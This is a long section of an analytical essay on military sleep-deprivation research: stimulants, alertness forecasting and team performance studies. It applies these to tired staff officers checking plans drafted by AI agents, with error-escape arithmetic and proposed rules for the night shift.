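### Caffeine, modafinil and dextroamphetamine

Walter Reed has compared caffeine with two prescription stimulants, modafinil and dextroamphetamine, in several studies. The institute concludes that well-timed caffeine in the right dose works as well as either, and recommends it as the stimulant for military operations. Its summary omits the doses compared and how long people had been awake. It also doesn't separate alertness from judgement, so it can't show whether an officer who feels awake again after a dose also judges doubtful reports better.

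Two other papers in the institute's bibliography cover more than alertness. Killgore and colleagues (2009) compared the three drugs' effects on executive functions, which include planning and switching between rules. The title of a 2011 paper by Killgore, Kamimori and Balkin states that caffeine protects against increased risk-taking during severe sleep deprivation. A checker who takes fewer risks might be less willing to sign a plan with an unresolved question, but he would still have to notice the question.

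Caffeine also helps with reasoning under fixed rules, according to *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*. Soldiers in the trial worked through two nights and could sleep only from 1330 to 1730 each day. They had been awake for more than 24 hours before the first of these sleeps. Caffeine improved their performance on all three measures in the title. Reaction time and vigilance are relevant to noticing an error, and logical reasoning is closer to recomputing a total.

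The evidence on judging changed facts is weaker. In Harrison and Horne's experiment, caffeine only partly restored people's memory of which set of photographs a face came from, so an officer could drink coffee, feel alert, and still confuse Monday's report on the bridge with Tuesday's.

A short test can miss the benefit of a remedy as well as the harm of sleep loss. Caldwell and colleagues describe two studies in which sleep-deprived army aviators took dextroamphetamine or a placebo and then did a ten-minute test of memory, arithmetic and monitoring. The drug affected only one of 11 measures. When the laboratory lengthened the same test to 20 minutes for its nap study, napping affected three of the four parts.

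Their own experiment supported this. Eighteen aviators and flight students repeated a 30-minute flight simulation several times over 38 hours awake, and the researchers analysed each ten-minute part separately, excluding one man whose computer had failed. The effects of sleep loss on missed radio instructions and on tracking became clearer as each session went on. Test sessions in a stimulant trial meant to apply to staff work should therefore last at least as long as it takes to read a plan.

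Stimulants can also make it harder to sleep at the next opportunity. The *Sleep Dispatch* gives a half-life of about 5 hours for caffeine and 15 hours for modafinil, so half of a dose taken at midnight is still in the body at about 0500 for caffeine and 1500 for modafinil. An officer who takes modafinil to finish a plan may have trouble sleeping after handing over at dawn. In one trial, modafinil also made people overestimate their own performance.

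### Forecasting who will be alert

Because people judge their own alertness poorly after many short nights, Walter Reed tries to predict it from records of their sleep. A wrist sensor records movement, and software counts long periods of stillness as sleep. A mathematical model combines the amount and timing of that sleep with the time of day to forecast how alert the person will be. According to the institute, all major US airlines use one of its models to schedule crews.

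Its newer tool, 2B-Alert, is available as a website and phone app. Users enter their sleep by hand or through a wearable device, and can add their caffeine intake. They also take occasional reaction-time tests in the app, which uses the results to estimate how strongly short nights affect them. If they need to be alert at a particular time, it calculates when to take caffeine and how much. An example in the *Sleep Dispatch* recommends that someone who has slept 5 hours take 100 milligrams, about a cup of weak coffee, at 0700 and again at 0900.

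A chief of staff could use such forecasts to decide which of two officers should read the plan at 0400, which would be better than asking who feels freshest. But reaction-time tests measure attention, and Van Dongen found that a person whose attention holds up well may not hold up well in processing information. The forecast should help find an officer who will notice the bridge's name, but it is a weaker guide to who can still weigh a conflicting report.

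The executive officer of the 18th Field Artillery Brigade added an occupational therapist to the staff to manage sleep data. Soldiers wore sensors that synchronised with their own phones, and the data went into software designed for managing athletes. The team loaded screenshots of the results into Maven, a military data system, for the commander's regular update.

Fyle and Nixon credit the project with better risk assessment and a lower risk of accidents from fatigue, but they report no counts of accidents, errors or delays, and the project had no comparison unit. The project did show that a headquarters can collect sleep records during an exercise and act on them, as this one did when it changed its planning because of the night shift's sleep debt. The brigade could have learned much more by also recording how many errors each shift let through in its orders.

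### When nobody can be spared

*Sleep in the United States Military*, a 2019 review, describes a paradox in the army's advice on sleep. The guide for leaders recommends more than 7 hours a night whenever possible and more than 9 in preparation for a period of short sleep, but another regulation requires only 4 hours during field training. The army's fitness manual, *Holistic Health and Fitness*, has since adopted Walter Reed's findings on banking sleep and on caffeine. It tells soldiers to sleep as much as operations allow, whereas earlier guidance set an upper limit, such as 7 to 9 hours.

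Small staffs may be unable to follow this advice. If a battalion has only one supply officer who knows the consumption rates by heart, someone who doesn't know them has to write the fuel paragraph while he sleeps. The 1987 review accepted that the US Army as a whole could not fight in shifts, but noted that the navy, the air force and army aviation routinely gave people 6 to 8 hours of sleep during continuous operations. It also noted that some army divisions, brigades and battalions had done so on a limited scale.

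Belenky and colleagues answer the objection with the artillery model mentioned earlier, in which McNally and colleagues (1989) counted the rounds each gun put on target per day. The unit that slept 4 hours a night led at first but fell behind the 7-hour unit by the third day.

If both units work whenever they are awake, one works 20 hours a day and the other 17. The unit working 20 hours produces more in total only while its hourly output stays above 17/20, or 85 percent, of the other unit's.

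The reply is weaker than it looks. The model was based on laboratory volunteers who had gone without any sleep, so the analysts had to extrapolate to people who sleep 4 hours a night. The review *Sleep in the United States Military* reports that soldiers who slept 4 hours were only 15 percent effective. This may be the same result, but the review attributes it to an artillery exercise at the National Training Center. Belenky and colleagues describe sleep records from the training centre and a computer model of gunnery as separate work, so the review may have merged the two.

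Even if the model is right, the unit that slept less was still ahead at 48 hours, which supports the objection for a crisis of that length. The model also measures only the volume of output. Extra rounds can make up for some that miss, but checking extra pages does not make up for an error in a fuel total that has already gone out. If a staff cuts sleep to check more documents, the quality of its checking could therefore fall before its output does, though the model can't show when.

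Time off duty also doesn't guarantee sleep. In a 2025 British study, *Reducing scheduled evening training does not improve recruits' sleep duration or quality*, the army ended scheduled training at 1830 so recruits could go to bed earlier. Over 12 weeks of basic training, they slept no longer and no better than recruits on the old programme. Officers coming off shift may likewise fill the time with other work unless somebody sends them to a dark, quiet place to sleep.

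For duties that nobody can postpone, the *Sleep Dispatch* advises soldiers on night operations to "double tap critical duties", meaning to do or check them twice. A small staff could do the two checks at different hours. The number of vehicles and their fuel consumption rarely change overnight, so the supply officer could recompute the total at 2000, while he is still fairly alert. He could then sleep from 2100 to 0200, away from the radios, and compare the route with the night's reports at 0300, an hour after waking. He would still be reading in the circadian low, but he would have slept for five hours, and the patrol's report on the bridge would already be in the log.

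## When tired staff are the only check on AI agents' work

The supply officer could check the fuel total at 2000 and the route at 0300 because a colleague had written one plan and left it unchanged. An AI agent can write a new version whenever a report comes in, at any hour. The officer then has to decide how much of each version to reread.

### What agents write for military staffs

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its personnel access to commercial language models. By late June 2026, over 1.6 million people had used it and had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, according to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026).

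Anyone in the Department of War can build an AI agent without programming, using a tool called Agent Designer. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists after-action reports and memos as examples of what these agents can write. Staff also use Google's Gemini model to write first drafts of white papers, prepare briefing materials for leaders and summarize key findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government*. Pentagon officials also say they use AI to generate reports for Congress, according to Hale's (2026) *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

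On 31 August the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT whose uses are closer to the work of an operations staff. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it supports document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. The department has cleared it for sensitive but unclassified information. Plans for real operations are usually classified, so a battalion at war probably couldn't use it to draft a resupply order.

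The Department of War launched Agent Network in June. Its agents continuously monitor intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to Potomac Officers Club. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the department, lists three regional commands as partners. MeriTalk reports that human-supervised agents "will" support operational planning, so the launch shows what the department intends more than what staffs do every night. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, notes continuing concern about how the military will govern such agents.

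Army Cyber Command has made the clearest statement about human approval. In October its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a human was in the loop for all of its agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command is also deciding, task by task, what agents may later do without a human check. These agents analyse and defend computer networks, so the statement doesn't cover supply tables. An agent's supply table presumably goes through the same review as a lieutenant's, with the same tired officer making the final check.

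### What changes for the checker

Human drafters slow down at night, as people did in the Canadian command-post experiment, so their colleagues should have fewer pages to check. Staff checking an AI agent's work don't get this reduction, because the agent drafts as fast at night as it does during the day.

*The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable. However, the vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, the trial lasted only two weeks, and experienced operators still had to find hidden assumptions that made some plans unworkable.

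The speed at which agents produce plans may overload a tired checker, but this is an inference, since a staff can choose to ask for fewer plans. Checking revisions could be a bigger burden than checking new plans. If an agent rewrites the resupply plan after each report, an officer who approved the fuel total in the third version can't assume that the fourth version has the same total. The officer has to reread the whole plan or trust a list of changes.

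The agent's errors also come in fluent prose, without the clues that a tired drafter leaves. A tired lieutenant who gets the fuel total wrong may also leave a sentence unfinished or a row empty, which could make the officer read the rest more carefully. War on the Rocks argues that better models could make errors harder to spot, because coherent writing can hide a weak assumption. It is also an inference that fluent prose lowers a tired officer's detection rate.

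The third change is that the officer knows less when he starts reading. An officer who writes the route paragraph himself has to choose a crossing, which gives him a reason to look up the latest reports on it. He may find the patrol's report that way, without suspecting an error. If an agent writes the paragraph, the officer sees only the name of a bridge in a finished sentence.

War on the Rocks similarly argues that reviewing a polished recommendation is a fundamentally different task from building one. The nearest experimental evidence is from Berlin, where students who had relied on the more automated aid had more trouble working by hand at night once they lost it. The experiment measured how well they diagnosed faults rather than how much they knew about the situation, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

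### People as the weakest point

Wesensten and colleagues at Walter Reed described the general problem in 2005, long before staffs had language models. They wrote about forces in which computer networks give everyone the same picture of the battlefield. They pointed out that signals can take many other routes around a broken connection, and concluded that the "point of greatest vulnerability" is the ability of the people at the screens to use the information. Modern forces also have fewer people who can back each other up, which could increase this vulnerability.

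The article argues that as the equipment improves, the outcome depends more on how well people think. It does not claim that networks make soldiers more sensitive to sleep loss or put more strain on their minds. Because the article does not compare units with and without networks, its claim is an argument rather than a finding.

The argument applies even more strongly to agents that draft plans. Wesensten and colleagues assumed that the network would deliver accurate information, which a tired person might fail to use. A language model can also get the information wrong, so the tired officer has to catch its errors as well as understand its output.

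Agents could also reduce the number of people who back each other up. War on the Rocks favours smaller headquarters, partly because they are harder for an enemy to find, but it warns that a headquarters with too few people may not cope when it loses a section chief or its network connection. The idea is still only a proposal, and War on the Rocks suggests testing it in one headquarters first.

The same article's counterpoint, that networks may give a sleepy soldier more time to decide, holds mainly against an enemy without the same technology. Fast drafting could also give a staff time to check the software's work. At Nellis, the software finished about 18 minutes before the human planners.

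But tired people don't always use the time they gain. The crews in the 1991 friendly-fire incident did not act on a warning from their thermal sights. A staff that gains 18 minutes at 0400 would need a routine that reserves that time for checking, or the officer may just sign the plan earlier.

### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach the units depends on how much the agent writes, how often it is wrong and how many of its errors the checker finds:

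escaped errors = claims × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The rates in this example are illustrative, because there seem to be no published measurements of an agent's error rate in staff plans or a tired officer's detection rate. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 400 claims a day, such as totals, times, place names and unit strengths, and 2 percent of them, or eight, are wrong. A rested officer who finds 80 percent of the errors misses 1.6 a day on average, while a tired officer who finds 60 percent misses 3.2. The tired officer misses twice as many errors even though his detection rate is only a quarter lower.

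If errors occur independently from claim to claim, the rested officer misses at least one error on about 80 percent of days, and the tired officer does on about 96 percent.

A second tired officer can catch many of the errors the first one misses, unless both tend to miss the same ones. If each officer has a 0.4 probability of missing a given error and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.4², or 0.16. On average, 1.28 of the eight errors then escape, which is fewer than with one rested officer.

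To allow for shared misses, give each officer a score of 1 for an error he misses and 0 for one he finds. The average score is m, and its variance is m(1 − m). The covariance of the two officers' scores is the probability that both miss the error, minus m². The correlation r is this covariance divided by the variance, so the covariance equals r × m × (1 − m). Adding m² gives the joint probability:

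probability that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.4 and r at 0.5, the chance that both officers miss an error is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.28, so they both miss 2.24 errors. Two tired officers now miss more than one rested officer. The second officer finds 60 percent of errors overall but only 30 percent of those the first one missed, and he finds none of those if r is 1.

| Claims a day | Checking | Errors in the drafts | Errors that escape |
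|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | One rested officer | 8 | 1.6 |
| 400 | One tired officer | 8 | 3.2 |
| 400 | Two tired officers, independent misses | 8 | 1.28 |
| 400 | Two tired officers, correlation 0.5 | 8 | 2.24 |
| 800 | One tired officer | 16 | 6.4 |
| 800 | Two tired officers, correlation 0.5 | 16 | 4.48 |
| 800 | One tired officer who reads only half | 16 | 11.2 |

Doubling the number of claims will probably lower the detection rate and so more than double the errors that escape. At one minute per claim, a rested officer needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to check 400 claims. If he works a quarter more slowly when tired, he needs almost 9 hours, and 800 claims would take nearly 18. If he has time to check only half of the 800, he misses all eight errors in the unread half and 3.2 in the half he reads. That total of 11.2 is three and a half times the 3.2 he would miss with 400 claims.

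Two officers who never discuss the draft can still show a correlation of 0.5 if some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose six of the eight errors are wrong sums, and the other two are errors about the terrain that can be found only by checking a patrol report that nobody has put on the map. Each officer independently finds 80 percent of the wrong sums but neither terrain error, so each finds 60 percent of the errors overall. On average, one officer misses 1.2 wrong sums and both terrain errors, for a total of 3.2. After both officers have checked, an average of 0.24 wrong sums and the same two terrain errors remain, for a total of 2.24.

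The formula gives the same result with a correlation of 0.5. Adding a third officer with the same map would reduce the total only to about 2.05. Putting the patrol's report on the map would help more.

The formula also counts every error equally, so a wrong date in a heading counts as much as an error about a destroyed bridge. To limit harm, a staff would need to estimate the error rate and the detection rate separately for claims that could strand a convoy if they were wrong.

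### Do tired teammates miss the same errors?

Studies of sleep-deprived teams have recorded how the teams talked and performed as the night went on, which gives some idea of whether a second person would still catch what the first one missed. They haven't measured whether teammates tended to miss the same errors.

In the 1977 fire direction study, every six-hour block included two lulls of 10 to 12 minutes with no new missions. Banderet and colleagues transcribed what the men said in these lulls, counted each separate thought as one unit of communication, and compared the standard phrases of the job with all other talk. They had results for three of the four teams.

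The teams talked less as the hours passed. The busiest pairs of lulls had 850 to 1,200 units of talk, depending on the team, and the quietest had about half as many. Team 2 used its lulls to rest and chat, with fewer than three standard phrases for every ten other remarks. Teams 1 and 4, which later withdrew, worked through their lulls to catch up, and started doing so before their backlogs grew. After 24 to 30 hours, their standard talk declined even though the backlogs kept growing. The men drifted to other topics and phrased their messages in nonstandard ways, which sometimes caused confusion.

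This matters for a staff because a second checker often catches an error by asking a question, and tired teams talk less. A chief of staff could also use the lulls as an early warning, since officers who work through every quiet spell may have no capacity left for the next busy one. But the evidence comes from only three teams, and Team 2 was also the most skilled, so skill may explain its relaxed lulls.

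Tired people can also discourage each other by talking. About 27 hours into their second run, the men of Team 2 told each other they doubted they could finish, although they had already completed a run of the same length. By then, negative remarks had reportedly increased by nearly 200 percent, which could mean that they had almost doubled or almost tripled. One can infer that if an officer says at 0400 that nobody can check this much text, his colleague may stop trying too, and the errors they miss would overlap more.

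The US Air Force later studied teams more like those in a modern operations centre. In *Effects of Fatigue on Simulation-Based Team Decision Making Performance*, Barnes, Coovert and colleagues (2004) tested ten teams of three officers who were waiting to train as air battle managers. One officer in each team controlled reconnaissance, one fighters and one bombers. After about 40 hours of training over a week, they stayed up from Friday evening until late Saturday morning and fought eight simulated battles of 40 minutes each. A team's score was the value of the enemy's losses minus the value of its own.

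Team scores fell as the night went on. They were also linked to the officers' oral temperature, which follows the body clock, and to how many addition problems the officers solved between battles. The researchers had expected other individual tests to track team performance too, but none did. The analysis used 231 observations but apparently counted each team's score once for every member, so there were only about 77 separate scores. No rested team fought the same battles for comparison.

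Early results from the same programme suggest how large the loss was. Barnes, Elliott and colleagues, in *Team Performance Modeling in Sustained Simulated C4ISR Operations*, report that the first four teams averaged 787 points in the battle that began at 6:30 p.m. and 439 in the one at 5:30 a.m. They also counted what one team said in these two battles:

| Kind of remark | 6:30 p.m. | 5:30 a.m. |
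|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 161 | 55 |
| Giving information about targets | 50 | 59 |
| Giving information about the team's own forces | 68 | 41 |
| Asking about targets | 6 | 19 |
| Asking about the team's own forces | 28 | 15 |
| Tiredness | 0 | 19 |

The officers talked about strategy a third as much before dawn. According to the article, they also asked for less information, but their requests add up to 34 in both battles. They asked more about the enemy and less about each other's aircraft. A staff that changed in the same way could keep following enemy reports while its sections stopped asking each other about trucks and fuel. This is weak evidence because it comes from one team in two battles.

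In *Communication and Decisionmaking in C4ISR Sustained Operations*, Harville, Elliott and colleagues (2003) predicted that tired people would "tunnel in" and overlook their teammates' difficulties. A second checker who did this would read his own section's paragraphs and skip the rest, leaving only one person to catch any errors there.

The link with oral temperature suggests another reason teammates miss the same errors, because those who keep the same hours reach their low point together. Suppose two officers each miss 20 percent of errors in the evening and 60 percent before dawn, and half of the errors arrive in each period. Each officer misses 40 percent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each period, 20 percent of errors get past both officers, compared with 16 percent if each had missed 40 percent in both periods. The correlation between their misses is about 0.17,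 and the staff could remove it by having the second officer read after he has slept.

An earlier Air Force study, which Barnes and colleagues summarise, had more encouraging results. Participants completed five overnight sessions over six to eight weeks. Fatigue clearly hurt performance in the first two sessions, but the effect faded, and by the fifth everyone did equally well at any hour. They had learned the six scenarios and how to play them with less effort. Staff who have rehearsed their checks many times might hold up better for the same reason, though a real battle won't repeat a familiar scenario.

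Baranski and colleagues also tested the subjects of their 2007 experiment in teams of four. In a simulated military surveillance task, three members judged how threatening each contact was and sent their judgements to a leader, who decided for the team. Sleep loss made decisions slower and less accurate, but less so in teams than when people did the same task alone. Because the three members judged separately, they were more like independent checkers than two officers reading over the same page would be. The study supports adding people to a night check, but it can't show how often they would miss the same errors.

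### The case against alarm

Tired people sometimes check machines more, as the students in Berlin did. Tired officers might also check an agent's draft more if they know the subject and can verify a claim quickly.

The comparison with a rested human drafter may also be unfair, because at 0400 the drafter would be tired too. In the illustration, an agent with a 2 percent error rate and a tired checker let 3.2 errors through. A human drafter with a 4 percent error rate would let the same number through even with a rested checker. If agents make fewer than half as many errors as the tired people they replace, units could receive better plans despite the worse checking. The result at Nellis suggests this, but it is based on viability ratings for prepared problems rather than error rates for orders written during a battle.

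The most attractive argument for AI agents is that they could give staff more time to sleep. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who helps lead the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent his team built while working with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

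These savings are large, but the figures come from a man whose job is to spread the tools. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes the task force's mission as speeding up their adoption. MeriTalk's report contains no error counts and no indication of whether the 15 hours include checking the agent's work.

The saved hours become sleep only if the headquarters leaves them free for it. Suppose four planners each spend 10 hours a day drafting and 6 on other work, a 16-hour day that leaves little margin for a full night's sleep. If an agent cuts the drafting by 85 percent, as in the cyber example, each planner's day shrinks to 7.5 hours before any extra checking. That leaves plenty of time to sleep and enough planners to keep a rested reviewer on duty at every hour. If the headquarters instead uses the savings to remove two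 planners, the remaining two must work 15 hours each. They are about as tired as before, and half as many people are available to check the drafts.

The headquarters could also keep all four planners and ask for more plans. Extra plans give a commander more choice, but someone has to check each one he might use. The optimistic case therefore holds only if the headquarters limits both staff cuts and the number of plans, and the commander makes sure staff sleep.

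### Rules for the night shift

The arithmetic and the sleep research support some practical rules, although nobody has tested them on a staff that works with agents. A rested officer should review any decision that the staff can't reverse. The staff can correct a briefing slide in the morning, but it can't undo a strike or the movement of a convoy that has already reached the river. Sorting documents by what would happen if they were wrong also helps the staff decide where to use its few alert hours.

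No officer should approve such a document alone between 0200 and 0600. If it can wait, someone who has slept and is no longer groggy from waking should read it. Otherwise, a second person should check it, and the commander should know that no rested person has read it. The commander needs to be able to make exceptions, because a late order can do more harm than a small error.

The second checker should look at different material from the first and, if possible, have slept at a different time. One officer could compare the plan with the night's reports while the other works from the supply data without seeing the agent's totals. Ordinary software could redo the sums. In the example with six wrong sums and two errors about the ground, reliable software with the correct inputs would correct all six sums, which is slightly better than adding a second tired officer. That officer could then sleep,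 and the first could focus on the bridge.

The staff should also limit the agent's output to what its officers can check before the deadline. If they can verify 300 claims, the agent shouldn't produce 800. The staff could ask the agent to mark every claim that has changed since the last approved version and to attach the supporting report to each claim about the ground. An officer would still have to open the report, because the agent can attach the wrong one. If a claim had no report attached, he would know where to send a patrol. Writing the route paragraph himself would take longer, but he would know why the plan uses that bridge.

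A headquarters could replace the illustrative rates with its own by planting known errors in drafts during an exercise. Suppose two tired officers separately check drafts containing 50 planted errors and each finds 30. If their misses are independent, about 8 errors should escape both. If about 14 do, the correlation between their misses is near 0.5, and the staff should look for something both officers lacked, such as an up-to-date map. Running the test at 1400 and again at 0400 would show how much the time of day affects detection, if half the officers take the night test first so that practice doesn't distort the comparison.
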